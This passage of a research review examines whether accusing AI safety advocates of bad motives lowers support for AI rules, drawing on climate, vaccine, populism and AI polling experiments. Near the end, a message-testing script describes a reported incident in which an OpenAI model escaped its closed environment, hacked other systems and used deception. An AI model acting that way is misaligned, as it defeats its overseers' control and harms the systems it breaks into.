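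Some opponents attack AI safety researchers essentially for becoming activists. If the public distrusted every scientist who takes a political position, these opponents could discredit a researcher just by pointing out that the researcher campaigns for a law.

*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), by John Kotcher and colleagues, tested whether a climate scientist loses credibility by taking a position. A co-author describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*. American adults read a biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and a Facebook post promoting an interview he had given. The post had six versions, ranging from a report of recent evidence to a call for a specific policy. Participants found Wilson as credible when he urged action on climate change, or argued for limiting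 emissions from coal plants, as when he only described evidence. The credibility of scientists in general did not noticeably fall either.

The exception was the post in which Wilson called for more nuclear power plants. It slightly reduced his credibility, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Kotcher and colleagues, quoted in IFLScience's *Scientists Shouldn’t Be Too Scared Of The Public When Discussing Climate Change*, suggest one explanation, which is that some people wrongly think nuclear power is a major cause of climate change and so doubt a scientist who calls it a solution. This explanation fits the small penalty that Attari and colleagues found for the same policy. In both experiments, opinions of the policy seem to have affected opinions of the speaker, whereas a motive attack is supposed to change opinions of the policy by changing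 opinions of the speaker.

Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports a sample of 1,235 people. If they were evenly divided, about 206 people read each version of the post, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations but not a much smaller one. A Facebook post is also a mild form of advocacy. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the scientist Simon Donner welcomes the findings but warns colleagues not to treat them as permission to say anything they like.

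Later experiments suggest that the cause a scientist advocates and the kind of advocacy both matter. van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the scientist slightly more credible when he urged them to do this than when the article was neutral, mainly because he seemed to care more. However, few people object to this advice, and even here advocacy helped less among people who were less worried about climate change.

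Scientists lose more credibility when their activism gets them arrested. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, had 636 Americans compare a climate scientist who mostly taught and did research with one whom police had arrested for blocking trains. People trusted the arrested scientist's good intentions less, by 0.67 standard deviations, and had less confidence in that scientist's findings, by 0.54. Their own intention to act on the problem was only 0.23 lower. In a separate experiment with 491 people, a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians seemed slightly less competent than one who gave interviews as a neutral expert, by 0.15 standard deviations, but people agreed with the two about equally.

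When a scientist advocates a policy, people may be reacting to the motives they think lie behind it. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) studied 2,453 Americans who read a scientist's statements on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Proposing a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in another, depending largely on whether he seemed to want to serve the public or to persuade it. In the revised estimates in *Correction* (2019), a controversial solution lowered his credibility by 0.38 points on flu, raised it by 0.26 on severe weather and made almost no difference on climate change. However, the study did not randomly assign readers' beliefs about his motives, so they may have disliked the solution first and suspected the motives afterwards.

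Many Americans also suspected climate scientists' motives already. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23% of adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Many of the rest may have learned little new from an accusation of self-interest.

### When the advocates lose support but the policy does not

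*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) measured policy support directly. The researchers gave 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, in others an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in the rest he joined it. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests.

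The scientist's involvement did not change people's views on whether to expand drilling. The data were about 39 times as likely if his involvement had no effect as if it had one. Trust in environmental scientists in general did not change either. Evidence was weak on whether joining the protest, rather than endorsing it, affected trust in the scientist himself, but if anything joining increased that trust.

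The comparison between the march and the blockade is more relevant to motive attacks, because the blockade did hurt the protesters' reputation. People thought it was much more radical than the march and supported the activists less, yet their views on drilling were about the same after either story. The evidence for this is weaker: the data were about eight times as likely if the type of protest made no difference to those views as if it did. Still, people thought worse of the advocates without turning against their cause.

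The table sets out which outcome each study measured. A dash means that there is no result for that outcome.

| Study | What people learned about the scientist | Trust in speaker | Belief in claim | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Conflict of interest or misconduct | – | Fell | – |
| Attari and colleagues (2016) | Large carbon footprint | Fell | – | – |
| Attari and colleagues (2019) | Large carbon footprint | Fell | – | Fell slightly for five of six policies |
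| Attari and colleagues (2019) | Large footprint, since reduced | Recovered | – | – |
| Kotcher and colleagues | Advocacy on climate change | Fell slightly for nuclear power only | – | – |
| Beall and colleagues | Advocacy on four topics | Rose or fell, depending on topic | – | – |
| van Sebille and colleagues | Advocacy of greener gardens | Rose slightly | – | – |
| Thürmer and colleagues | Arrest at a protest | Fell | Fell | – |
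| Dablander and colleagues | Support for a protest | Little sign of change | – | No change |

Only the 2019 carbon footprint experiment and the protest experiment measured support for a policy, and their results differed. One reason may be that living in a wasteful house suggests a researcher doesn't mean what he says, while going to a protest suggests that he does. Accusing an AI safety advocate of secretly being after money is more like the carbon footprint case, because it also suggests insincerity.

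The two experiments also differ in how much depended on one person. In the carbon footprint experiment, the researcher was the only person recommending the policy, and participants had just read his case for it. In the protest experiment, the scientist was one supporter among many, and oil drilling was a familiar political issue. AI rules also have many advocates, who have different interests and often disagree, so a voter who decides that one is a fraud can still listen to the others. To do more damage, an opponent would have to discredit them all at once, for example by claiming that they are secretly working together.

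## Conspiracy claims and anti-elite rhetoric on climate and COVID-19

A conspiracy theory can discredit a whole group of advocates at once. Jolley and Douglas's *The social consequences of conspiracism* defines conspiracy theories as explanations that attribute events to secret plots by powerful forces rather than to accidents or open activity. In the climate version, scientists maintain a hoax to get research funding, and some people now say much the same about the risks of AI. Experiments that show people such claims are therefore the closest existing test of what happens when people hear that AI safety advocates are malicious.

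### Hearing that climate science is a hoax

Jolley and Douglas divided 191 students at a British university, most of them women, into three groups. One group read an article claiming that climate change was a hoax, that climate scientists were just chasing funding, and that global temperatures had fallen for four decades after 1940. Another read an article defending climate science, and the control group read nothing. All the students then rated how likely they were, over the next 12 months, to take steps such as choosing efficient light bulbs or walking more, and to take part in politics, such as by voting or donating.

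Jolley and Douglas (2014), in *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions*, used the same design with 188 American adults. This time the hostile article accused people in the vaccine industry of misrepresenting data for profit and argued that vaccines do more harm than good. Participants then imagined they had a baby and decided whether to vaccinate her against a made-up disease.

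In *The conspiracy-effect*, van der Linden (2015) divided 316 American adults, recruited online, into three groups. One group watched two minutes of *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, another watched a United Nations clip in favour of climate action, and the control group solved a word puzzle.

| Conspiracy message | Outcome | Saw the message | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate article | Intention to cut one's carbon footprint (1 to 7) | 3.36 | 3.81 |
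| Climate article | Intention to take part in politics (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.14 |
| Vaccine article | Intention to vaccinate the child (1 to 7) | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| Climate video | Estimated share of climate scientists who think humans are causing climate change | 61% | 70% |
| Climate video | Signed a petition against global warming | 20% | 27% |

Apart from the petition, these differences are statistically significant and amount to between 0.35 and 0.5 standard deviations, which is large for a short article or a two-minute clip. But none of the three experiments asked about support for a law or policy. The petition comes closest. Van der Linden's figures imply that 20 out of 100 people signed it after the conspiracy video, 30 out of 113 in the control group and 38 out of 97 after the pro-climate video. The odds of signing were therefore about 31% lower after the conspiracy video than in the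 control group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Van der Linden reports that the conspiracy video cut the odds by 61% compared with the control group, but that figure is the gap between the two videos.

The experiments were also small, so they could have exaggerated a real effect. Jolley and Douglas had about 60 people per group, and at that size only a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations or more is statistically significant. A smaller true effect would reach significance only if the experiment overestimated it.

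Another problem is that Jolley and Douglas dropped people who read too fast or, in the vaccine experiment, failed attention checks. In that experiment they dropped 26 of the 86 people assigned to the conspiracy article but only 13 of the 79 in the control group. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if the same kinds of people stay in each. Some people may have rushed through the article because they thought it was nonsense, and they would have been the hardest to persuade.

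### The accusation and the false facts

The hostile articles on climate and vaccines accused people of greed and also disputed the science, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from the attack on motives.

In the vaccine experiment, Jolley and Douglas estimated how much of the fall in people's intention to vaccinate went along with changes in their other beliefs. Their figures imply that greater fear of vaccines accounts for 0.27 points of the 0.60-point fall. They also count lower trust in government and companies as part of the explanation, though their figures imply that it accounts for less than 0.01 points. The analysis is only suggestive, because they didn't vary fear and trust separately, but it fits the idea that people avoid a vaccine mainly because they think it is dangerous, whatever they think of the company that makes it.

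In the climate experiment, the article did not reduce overall trust in seven sources of information on climate change. Climate scientists were only one of the seven, so this measure could easily miss a loss of trust in them. Disappointment with climate scientists rose by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Even so, most readers don't seem to have accepted the conspiracy. Their average rating of how likely it was to be true rose from 2.57 to 3.23 on a seven-point scale, still on the unlikely side.

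People's sense of political powerlessness changed by far the most, rising 0.9 points on a six-point scale. Jolley and Douglas found something similar in an earlier experiment with 168 students. Some read an article suggesting that the British government was behind events such as the death of Princess Diana, and the rest read a rebuttal. Those who read the conspiracy article felt more powerless than the others and less inclined to take part in politics, although they trusted institutions about as much.

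This suggests that conspiracy claims could hurt a cause without changing anyone's mind about it. People who think hidden forces decide everything may see no point in voting or writing to a politician. If the same happened with AI, polls could show steady support for safety rules while fewer people did anything to get them passed.

A later study, described in PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, did measure support for action. Misinformation made people think that fewer scientists agreed about climate change. This went along with changes in related beliefs and, through them, with lower support for public action. The misinformation affected even an audience that was fairly liberal on average. However, van der Linden told PsyPost that a main tactic of such misinformation is to cast doubt on how far scientists agree, for example by using fake experts. This differs from claiming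 that the real experts are corrupt, although a conspiracy theory can do both.

### Politicians who attack the elite

Much political rhetoric accuses an elite of corruption without alleging a specific plot. Political scientists call this rhetoric populist when it sets a corrupt elite against a virtuous people. *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus* (Merkley 2020) tested whether populist rhetoric makes people resist experts.

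Merkley describes the experiment, which had 3,614 American participants, in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned what experts agree on about climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and water fluoridation. Participants were also randomly assigned to read either a nonpolitical story or a lightly edited news report of a Donald Trump campaign rally that contained populist rhetoric. Merkley attributed the report's key quotation either to the independent senator Angus King or to a politician from the reader's own side (Trump for Republicans and Bernie Sanders for everyone else). Participants then said how far they agreed with the experts.

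Merkley also measured how much each person distrusted experts in general, an attitude he calls anti-intellectualism. Learning about the consensus raised agreement by six points among people with little of this distrust but lowered it by nine points among the most distrustful. Distrust predicted people's reactions to the consensus twice as strongly if they had read the populist article.

So the rhetoric changed how strongly people's existing distrust affected their agreement. It didn't necessarily create any distrust. Nor did it necessarily lower agreement on average, since the gap between trusting and distrustful people could also widen if the trusting ones became more receptive. In his doctoral thesis, *When experts talk, does anyone listen*, Merkley describes the effect as priming, which means bringing an existing attitude to the front of people's minds. He estimates that 20% to 25% of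 Americans distrust experts. An attack on AI researchers that worked only by priming would mostly affect these people, many of whom may never have been listening to the researchers.

The experiment also measured agreement with experts' conclusions, such as that genetically modified food is safe, rather than support for a law. Most of these conclusions favour a technology, whereas AI safety advocates warn about one. Populists who distrust scientists may distrust the owners of AI companies even more, so anti-elite rhetoric might not make them oppose rules for those companies.

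The effect of populist language is also hard to isolate. In PsyPost's *Populist appeals often signal ideology even when no policies are mentioned*, the political scientist Fabian Neuner finds that people can infer a speaker's positions on other issues from such language, even if the speaker names no policy. People who hear a politician attack the elite may therefore be responding to those inferred positions as well as to the accusation. Merkley also used politicians from the participants' own side, which adds a party cue like the ones in Cohen's welfare experiments.

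Peresman, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Populists Listen to Expertise*, gave over 7,500 people in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic short scenarios in which an expert authority offered advice. They varied the source of the advice and the strength of the argument for it. People with more populist attitudes accepted the advice less often, but a strong argument increased acceptance as much among them as among other participants. The more populist participants were also more likely to think the advice was badly reasoned or politically biased, which almost entirely accounted for their lower acceptance.

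Participants already held their populist attitudes before the experiment, so the link between those attitudes and rejecting advice is a correlation. The experiment did vary the strength of the arguments, and the effect of a strong argument is encouraging for advocates of AI rules because it suggests that a good case for a rule can still persuade people who suspect its sponsors. But Peresman and colleagues did not test attacks on the experts. They cite earlier experiments in which anti-elite messages led people to judge experts more harshly, and note that the effect seemed particularly strong among people who already thought poorly of scientists.

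### Distrust of experts during the pandemic

For *Anti-intellectualism and the Mass Public’s Response to the Covid-19 Pandemic*, Merkley and Loewen (2020) surveyed 27,615 Canadians between March and July 2020. People who distrusted experts worried less about COVID-19, kept less distance from others and believed more false claims about the disease, even after Merkley and Loewen accounted for political ideology and other differences.

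The most telling evidence concerns masks, because Canadian officials changed their advice. They first discouraged ordinary people from wearing masks, accepted in early April that masks could help, and officially recommended them on 20 May. In the survey of 9 to 11 April, distrust of experts was not clearly linked to mask use. By early July, mask use had risen from 21% to 81% among people who trusted experts most, but had reached only 46% among people more distrustful than about 95% of the sample.

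Merkley and Loewen also interviewed 4,910 of the participants twice. Mask use started at just over 20% both among the most trusting and among people with high distrust. Between the interviews, it rose by about 23 points in the first group and about 7 points in the second. The gap opened only as the advice changed, which makes it more plausible that distrust led people to reject the advice. If some fixed trait had made distrustful people dislike masks, they should have worn them less from the start.

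This evidence is still correlational, as Merkley and Loewen acknowledge, because nobody can randomly assign people to distrust experts. Another trait of distrustful people, such as a dislike of being told what to do, could have made them resist the new advice. The study also included two experiments, but they randomised news headlines. The people who trusted experts most were 27 points more likely to choose a story if it was about COVID-19, and 7 points more likely if the headline featured an expert. Both preferences weakened as distrust rose. This shows that distrustful people seek out less expert advice, but not how an accusation would affect them.

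Another result suggests that trust in experts is not fragile. Critics could have used the reversal on masks to call experts dishonest or incompetent, yet Merkley and Loewen found no significant difference in trust between people interviewed before and after the announcements. Over the whole period, the share of re-interviewed participants who trusted doctors and scientists fell by only about two percentage points.

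### The climate emails of 2009

In November 2009, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in Britain and posted online more than a thousand emails and documents from its Climatic Research Unit. Critics called the affair Climategate and said the emails showed that scientists had exaggerated warming, suppressed research they disagreed with and conspired to delete messages. Investigations later cleared the two scientists at the centre of it, Phil Jones and Michael Mann. The affair is useful here because the public heard the accusation of conspiracy in ordinary news, along with denials and competing stories.

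*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared a survey of 2,164 American adults from autumn 2008 with one of 1,001 adults that began on 24 December 2009. Between the two surveys, the share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell by nine percentage points, to 74%.

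Only 29% of Americans had heard of the emails, and about a quarter had followed the story even a little. Of that quarter, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference and 5% said it had raised their trust. Among those following the story, 80% of conservatives and 9% of liberals said they trusted scientists less. A strongly individualistic outlook predicted a loss of trust better than conservative politics did.

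These figures mean that about 13% of all adults said the emails had made them trust scientists less. The emails probably don't explain the whole nine-point fall, even though that share is large enough to account for it. Many of the conservatives who lost trust may have had little to begin with, and someone who goes from distrusting scientists somewhat to distrusting them strongly doesn't change the share who trust them. People are also poor judges of what influenced them, as Cohen's students were.

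Other events could have contributed to the decline. Leiserowitz and colleagues point out that American unemployment rose from 6.6% to 10.0% over the period, news coverage of climate change dropped, and December 2009 was unusually cold and snowy in much of the country. Polls had also found falling belief in global warming by the spring of 2009, months before the emails became public, so the emails can't have started the decline, though they may have deepened it.

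Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher who studies public opinion, was even more sceptical. He argues in Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that Climategate has had limited impact* that scientists were overreacting and that a sharp drop in the public's regard for them was very unlikely. Hulme (2013), in *Extract from Chapter 50 Climategate*, doubts that the Climategate emails alone explain the loss of trust in climate scientists in Britain, because trust in many other institutions and professions had also fallen.

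William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith studied Google searches. According to Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014), sceptical searches about global warming jumped after the emails came out but soon returned to their earlier level. There were more such searches in the year before the affair than in the year after. Anderegg and Goldsmith conclude that the affair caused no long-term change in climate scepticism.

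That conclusion goes further than the data, because searches measure curiosity, and a person who has decided that climate scientists are frauds has little reason to keep searching for the topic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Americans losing interest in global warming* also objects that the method of inferring public interest from Google searches comes from a British study and may not apply to Americans.

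The surveys suggest a slower recovery than the searches do. By May 2011, belief that global warming was happening had partly recovered, from 57% to 64%, but trust in scientists was only 76%, compared with 74% at the height of the affair and about 83% in 2008. The emails may not be the reason trust stayed low, but most people can lose interest in a scandal within months without regaining their earlier trust.

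Lewandowsky (2014), in *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest*, followed up the search data by looking at blogs. Sceptical bloggers' fascination with the emails kept growing while the public's faded, according to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014). This could matter politically, since a few committed people who repeat an accusation for years can influence a party or legislature even if most voters have forgotten it. It also means that one-off experiments miss what happens to the most exposed audience.

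The emails are a better guide to the effects of a real campaign than a two-minute video, and they suggest those effects are smaller and more concentrated. Most people never heard the accusation, and those who lost trust were largely already inclined to doubt climate science. In van der Linden's experiment, everyone in the conspiracy group saw the video, and he found no significant difference in its effect between liberals and conservatives, though his sample was too small to rule one out. The emails may also have had a more concentrated effect because people who choose their own news can avoid accusations against scientists they like. None of the studies of the emails isolates their effect on support for climate laws.

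### Warning people in advance

Advocates who expect an attack can try to prepare the public for it. Psychologists call this inoculation because, as with a vaccine, people get a weakened form of a misleading argument before they encounter the full version. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, tested it on misinformation about whether climate scientists agree.

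PsyPost reports that, without a warning, the misinformation cancelled out the effect of accurate information among Democrats and independents, and more than cancelled it among Republicans. A general warning preserved about a third of that effect, and a more detailed one preserved about two thirds. The warnings worked about equally well for all three groups and did not seem to backfire among people inclined to reject climate science.

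It is unclear how well such warnings would work against an attack on motives. A warning can give people the correct figure for scientific agreement in advance, but there is no comparable figure for an advocate's motives. Warnings also often include the claim that vested interests are trying to mislead the public. That claim is itself an attack on motives, and it might encourage people to ask what the advocates stand to gain as well.

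Rebuttals seem to change beliefs more easily than behaviour. In the vaccine experiment, people who read the article defending vaccines believed conspiracy claims about 0.6 points less than the control group on a seven-point scale. Their intention to vaccinate was only 0.2 points higher, which could be due to chance. But intentions in the control group were already fairly high. Also, nobody read both the accusation and the rebuttal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rebuttal could undo the accusation's effect.

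Few studies have tested advance warnings against conspiracy claims in particular. *Conspiracy narratives and vaccine hesitancy*, a review of research on vaccines, found 12 studies of ways to reduce the impact of such claims, and only two of them tested an advance warning.

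## Experiments on messages and messengers about AI

A short search of preprints and the wider web found no direct test of attacks on AI safety advocates' motives. The search covered regulatory capture, endorsements by companies and academics, billionaire funding, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and has funded much AI safety work. It didn't cover the charge that advocates are spreading hype, so it could have missed a relevant study.

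*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a design that nearly suits this question, but it studied persuasion by a chatbot. Participants gave their view on a topic before and after talking with a chatbot that tried to change it. Some were randomly chosen to read a general warning first, and in one of the studies another group read both the warning and a description of the chatbot's specific motives. As the title indicates, the intervention made people harder to persuade. Researchers could run the same experiment with an AI safety campaigner in place of the chatbot and an AI testing law as the topic. The effect might well be smaller, because participants have little reason to doubt what researchers tell them about a chatbot but can dismiss what an opponent says about a campaigner.

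The only experiment on billionaires that the search found was about taxes. *Billionaire Superstar* (Perez-Truglia and Yusof, 2024) studied how the public image of billionaires affects support for taxing them, using a sample of 9,013 Americans. It is a poor guide to support for AI rules, because thinking badly of billionaires gives someone a reason to tax them more but also to be wary of a safety law that billionaires paid to promote.

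The experiments that concern AI vary the policy's sponsor, the messenger or the message. None of them tests the effect of accusing supporters of AI rules of bad motives.

### Bernie Sanders' name on an AI law

*What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, describes a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults that tested the effect of naming a distrusted sponsor. The survey asked about a proposed law that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had suggested the idea. About half of the participants, chosen at random, read a version that named him, and the rest read one that didn't.

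Adding Sanders' name lowered support for the law from 69% to 64% overall and from 59% to 48% among Republicans.

Verasight doesn't give the size of the two groups or say whether the differences are statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the overall five-point fall is about five points, so the true effect could be anything from almost zero to ten points. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, their 11-point fall only just exceeds its margin of error of about ten points. They would also account for nearly four of the five points lost overall, which means support among everyone else hardly changed.

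This is the only experiment here that changes the sponsor of an AI law and measures support for the law, but it resembles the party experiments more than a motive attack. Nobody told participants that Sanders was greedy or wanted power. Republicans already knew him as an opponent, and because he calls himself a democratic socialist, they may also have inferred something from his name about what the fund was for.

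The law isn't a safety rule either. It would take half of the companies' stock, which is far more drastic than making them test their models. Verasight reports no comparison of sponsors for safety rules, such as making companies disclose safety test results, which 89% of participants supported. With support that high, even an unpopular sponsor would probably leave a large majority in favour. But more people could also withdraw their support, and some of them may never have thought about the subject before the survey.

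### Scientists and journalists with the same message

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy and helps cut carbon emissions, and two read that AI uses as much energy as whole countries. Within each pair, one group got the message from a scientist and the other from a journalist. The fifth group read nothing.

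Participants then rated how likely they were to support more environmental regulation of AI companies, on a scale from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing averaged about 42. The negative message raised support by 5.4 points. The positive message lowered it by 4.2 points, a change that was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract lists it among the effects.

Even the 5.4-point rise is less certain than it looks. Brodeur and colleagues got p = 0.027 with a one-sided test, which counts only evidence for an effect in the predicted direction. This is legitimate because they had registered the prediction in advance, but the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.054, just short of significance.

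The messages changed beliefs much more than they changed support for rules. On another scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, over five times its effect on support for regulation. The 2019 experiment on climate researchers' carbon footprints similarly found a large fall in credibility and a small fall in policy support.

Messages changed support more for policies closer to their subject. The positive message was largely about energy-efficient buildings, and it raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. By the same logic, telling people that a company wants to shut out its rivals should reduce support for a licensing scheme more than for a duty to report accidents.

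Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the messenger hardly mattered. Whether the message came from the scientist or the journalist made a statistically significant difference to only one outcome, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. With so many outcomes measured, that result could easily be due to chance. They also cite an earlier study of home heating, which compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness and likewise found that only the content made a difference.

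For regulation, though, the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a modest messenger effect. The negative message raised support by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist. If the groups were about the same size, the overall figure implies a rise of about 3.3 points when it came from a journalist. The reported p-values suggest that the gap between the two has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, which is larger than the message's overall effect. The positive message had a larger effect when it came from a journalist, so the results don't consistently show that scientists are more persuasive.

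The two messengers were also fairly similar. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so a reader who trusted scientists could accept either version, and neither messenger had an obvious stake. A motive attack aims to make a seemingly disinterested scientist look like a paid lobbyist. To imitate that, the experiment would have needed a version in which the scientist owned shares in a company that would profit from the regulation.

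*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) included messengers with a clearer stake. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults saw an imitation social media post about a risk of AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Zhang measured the credibility of the information, fear of AI, and trust in AI and science, but did not ask about rules.

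The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* describes a survey in which American voters read quotations about AI without being told who had said them. The speakers were OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV. Voters agreed most with the Pope's statement and next most with Hawley's. Since the quotations were unnamed, voters can't have been deferring to the Pope or punishing Altman for running an AI company. Repeating the survey with names on half of the quotations would show how much each speaker helps or harms his own argument.

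### "Tech tycoons" and "misplaced fears"

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger survey experiment on what politicians say about AI, with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. In October and early November 2024, participants read one of three short speeches by an invented politician, or no speech.

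The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, mentioned both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

The pessimistic speech predicts that "tech tycoons" will end up with the benefits of AI, and the balanced speech raises this as a possibility. Neither accuses the tycoons of planning it, so the claim is not about anyone's motives. The claim also concerns people who build AI, whereas this report is about attacks on people who want to restrain it.

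The optimistic speech comes closer to attacking those who warn about AI. In it, the politician promises not to let "misplaced fears" stop technological progress. This implies that they are mistaken, but not that they are lying or have something to gain.

After the speeches, participants said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Of those who had read no speech, 64% said yes, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The petitions matched the speeches, so one asked politicians to promote AI, one to protect workers from it, and one to do both. The table shows how each speech changed these shares, in percentage points.

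| Speech | Wants intervention, all countries | United States | Germany | Italy | Would sign a petition, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 | No significant change |

The two speeches that mention tech tycoons raised demand for intervention. That increase can't be attributed to the mention of tycoons, because both speeches also warned about jobs, and the pessimistic speech made people 12 points more likely to bring up job losses when they explained their answer. But the result suggests that people can be hostile to a wealthy elite and also want more government action on AI.

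The effect of the optimistic speech is less certain. Its overall effect of −2.6 points is statistically significant in the main analysis, which adjusts for participants' age, job and other characteristics, but a simpler test without those adjustments gives p = 0.095. The fall was clearest in the United States, at 5.7 points. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between countries, so the American figure may partly reflect chance. If it is right, a politician who dismissed fears of AI without attacking anyone's motives could cut demand for intervention by several points. A test of motive attacks therefore needs a comparison group that hears only ordinary criticism.

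The fall in demand for intervention came entirely from people who were already pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. The speeches tended to weaken people's earlier views, moving both pessimists and optimists towards the middle. In Merkley's experiment, populist rhetoric instead increased the influence of people's existing distrust of experts. Perhaps a prediction about jobs gives people a reason to reconsider, while an attack on an elite mainly reminds them whom they dislike. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

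Supporting "intervention" also isn't the same as supporting safety rules, since someone who wants the government to subsidise AI could answer yes. When participants chose among nine specific policies, all three speeches, even the one praising AI, slightly raised support for the pair that constrained big technology companies. Those two policies were stronger regulation of AI and social media, mostly to protect privacy, and breaking up the largest companies. None of the nine involved testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

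### Opinions and signatures

The balanced speech made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to say they would sign any petition. The pessimistic speech did not reduce willingness to sign, so Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI discourages political action is too broad. Nearly all of the signatures lost because of the balanced speech were for the petition to promote AI, so it did little harm to the campaign for protecting workers.

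The optimistic speech reduced the share of people willing to sign the petition to protect workers by 2.3 percentage points overall and by 5.2 points in the United States. That is a fairly large drop, given that only about 17% of the control group would sign. Jolley and Douglas's article about a climate hoax also made people less willing to act, but the optimistic speech had a similar effect without mentioning a conspiracy.

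About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, or 3%, actually signed. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match those signatures to the speeches, so the experiment doesn't show whether any speech changed what people did.

Participants couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about the speech they had read. Many people in a real audience would not take in the message at all, so a speech would probably affect the general public less than it affected the participants. The requirement also led some people to quit the survey, especially younger and less educated ones. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the answers to allow for this and got slightly stronger results.

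A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the participants about two months later found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy. The follow-up was too small to detect a lasting effect of two or three points, and in the meantime Americans had elected Donald Trump and the German government had collapsed. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that the effects of a single message fade.

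Battiston and colleagues also asked participants to write arguments for or against intervention, and used a language model to sort the answers by theme. The themes included distrust of AI companies, for instance over their pursuit of profit, and distrust of politicians, for instance over corruption, but not distrust of people who warn about AI. Because the researchers chose the themes themselves, this is only weak evidence that few participants thought of that objection. The evidence also dates from late 2024, when the main parties in all three countries seldom mentioned AI and most voters had probably heard little about the people campaigning on it.

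### Warnings from the heads of AI companies

The people who run AI companies are the easiest advocates to accuse of self-interest. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the research company Engagious tested these executives' warnings on small groups of Americans. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a message, so researchers can follow their reactions moment by moment. Engagious held sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, in one round in late July 2026 and another in August.

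In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

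Conservatives may have rejected the first script because they distrusted the three men. But people can take a warning seriously without trusting the person who gives it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), Musk's warnings about AI resonated with many people, even though a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk.

The conservatives may equally have found the danger too remote. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people resist talk of extinction, whoever it comes from, because they tend to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. In a test of messages with 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to get people involved, and warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach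 and colleagues want to mobilise the public in favour of AI rules, so they have no obvious reason to play down the appeal of warnings about existential risk.

The Hugging Face story removed the company heads and replaced a prediction with an event. Either change could have helped, but Engagious made others too. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, after which participants brought up films such as *Terminator*. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

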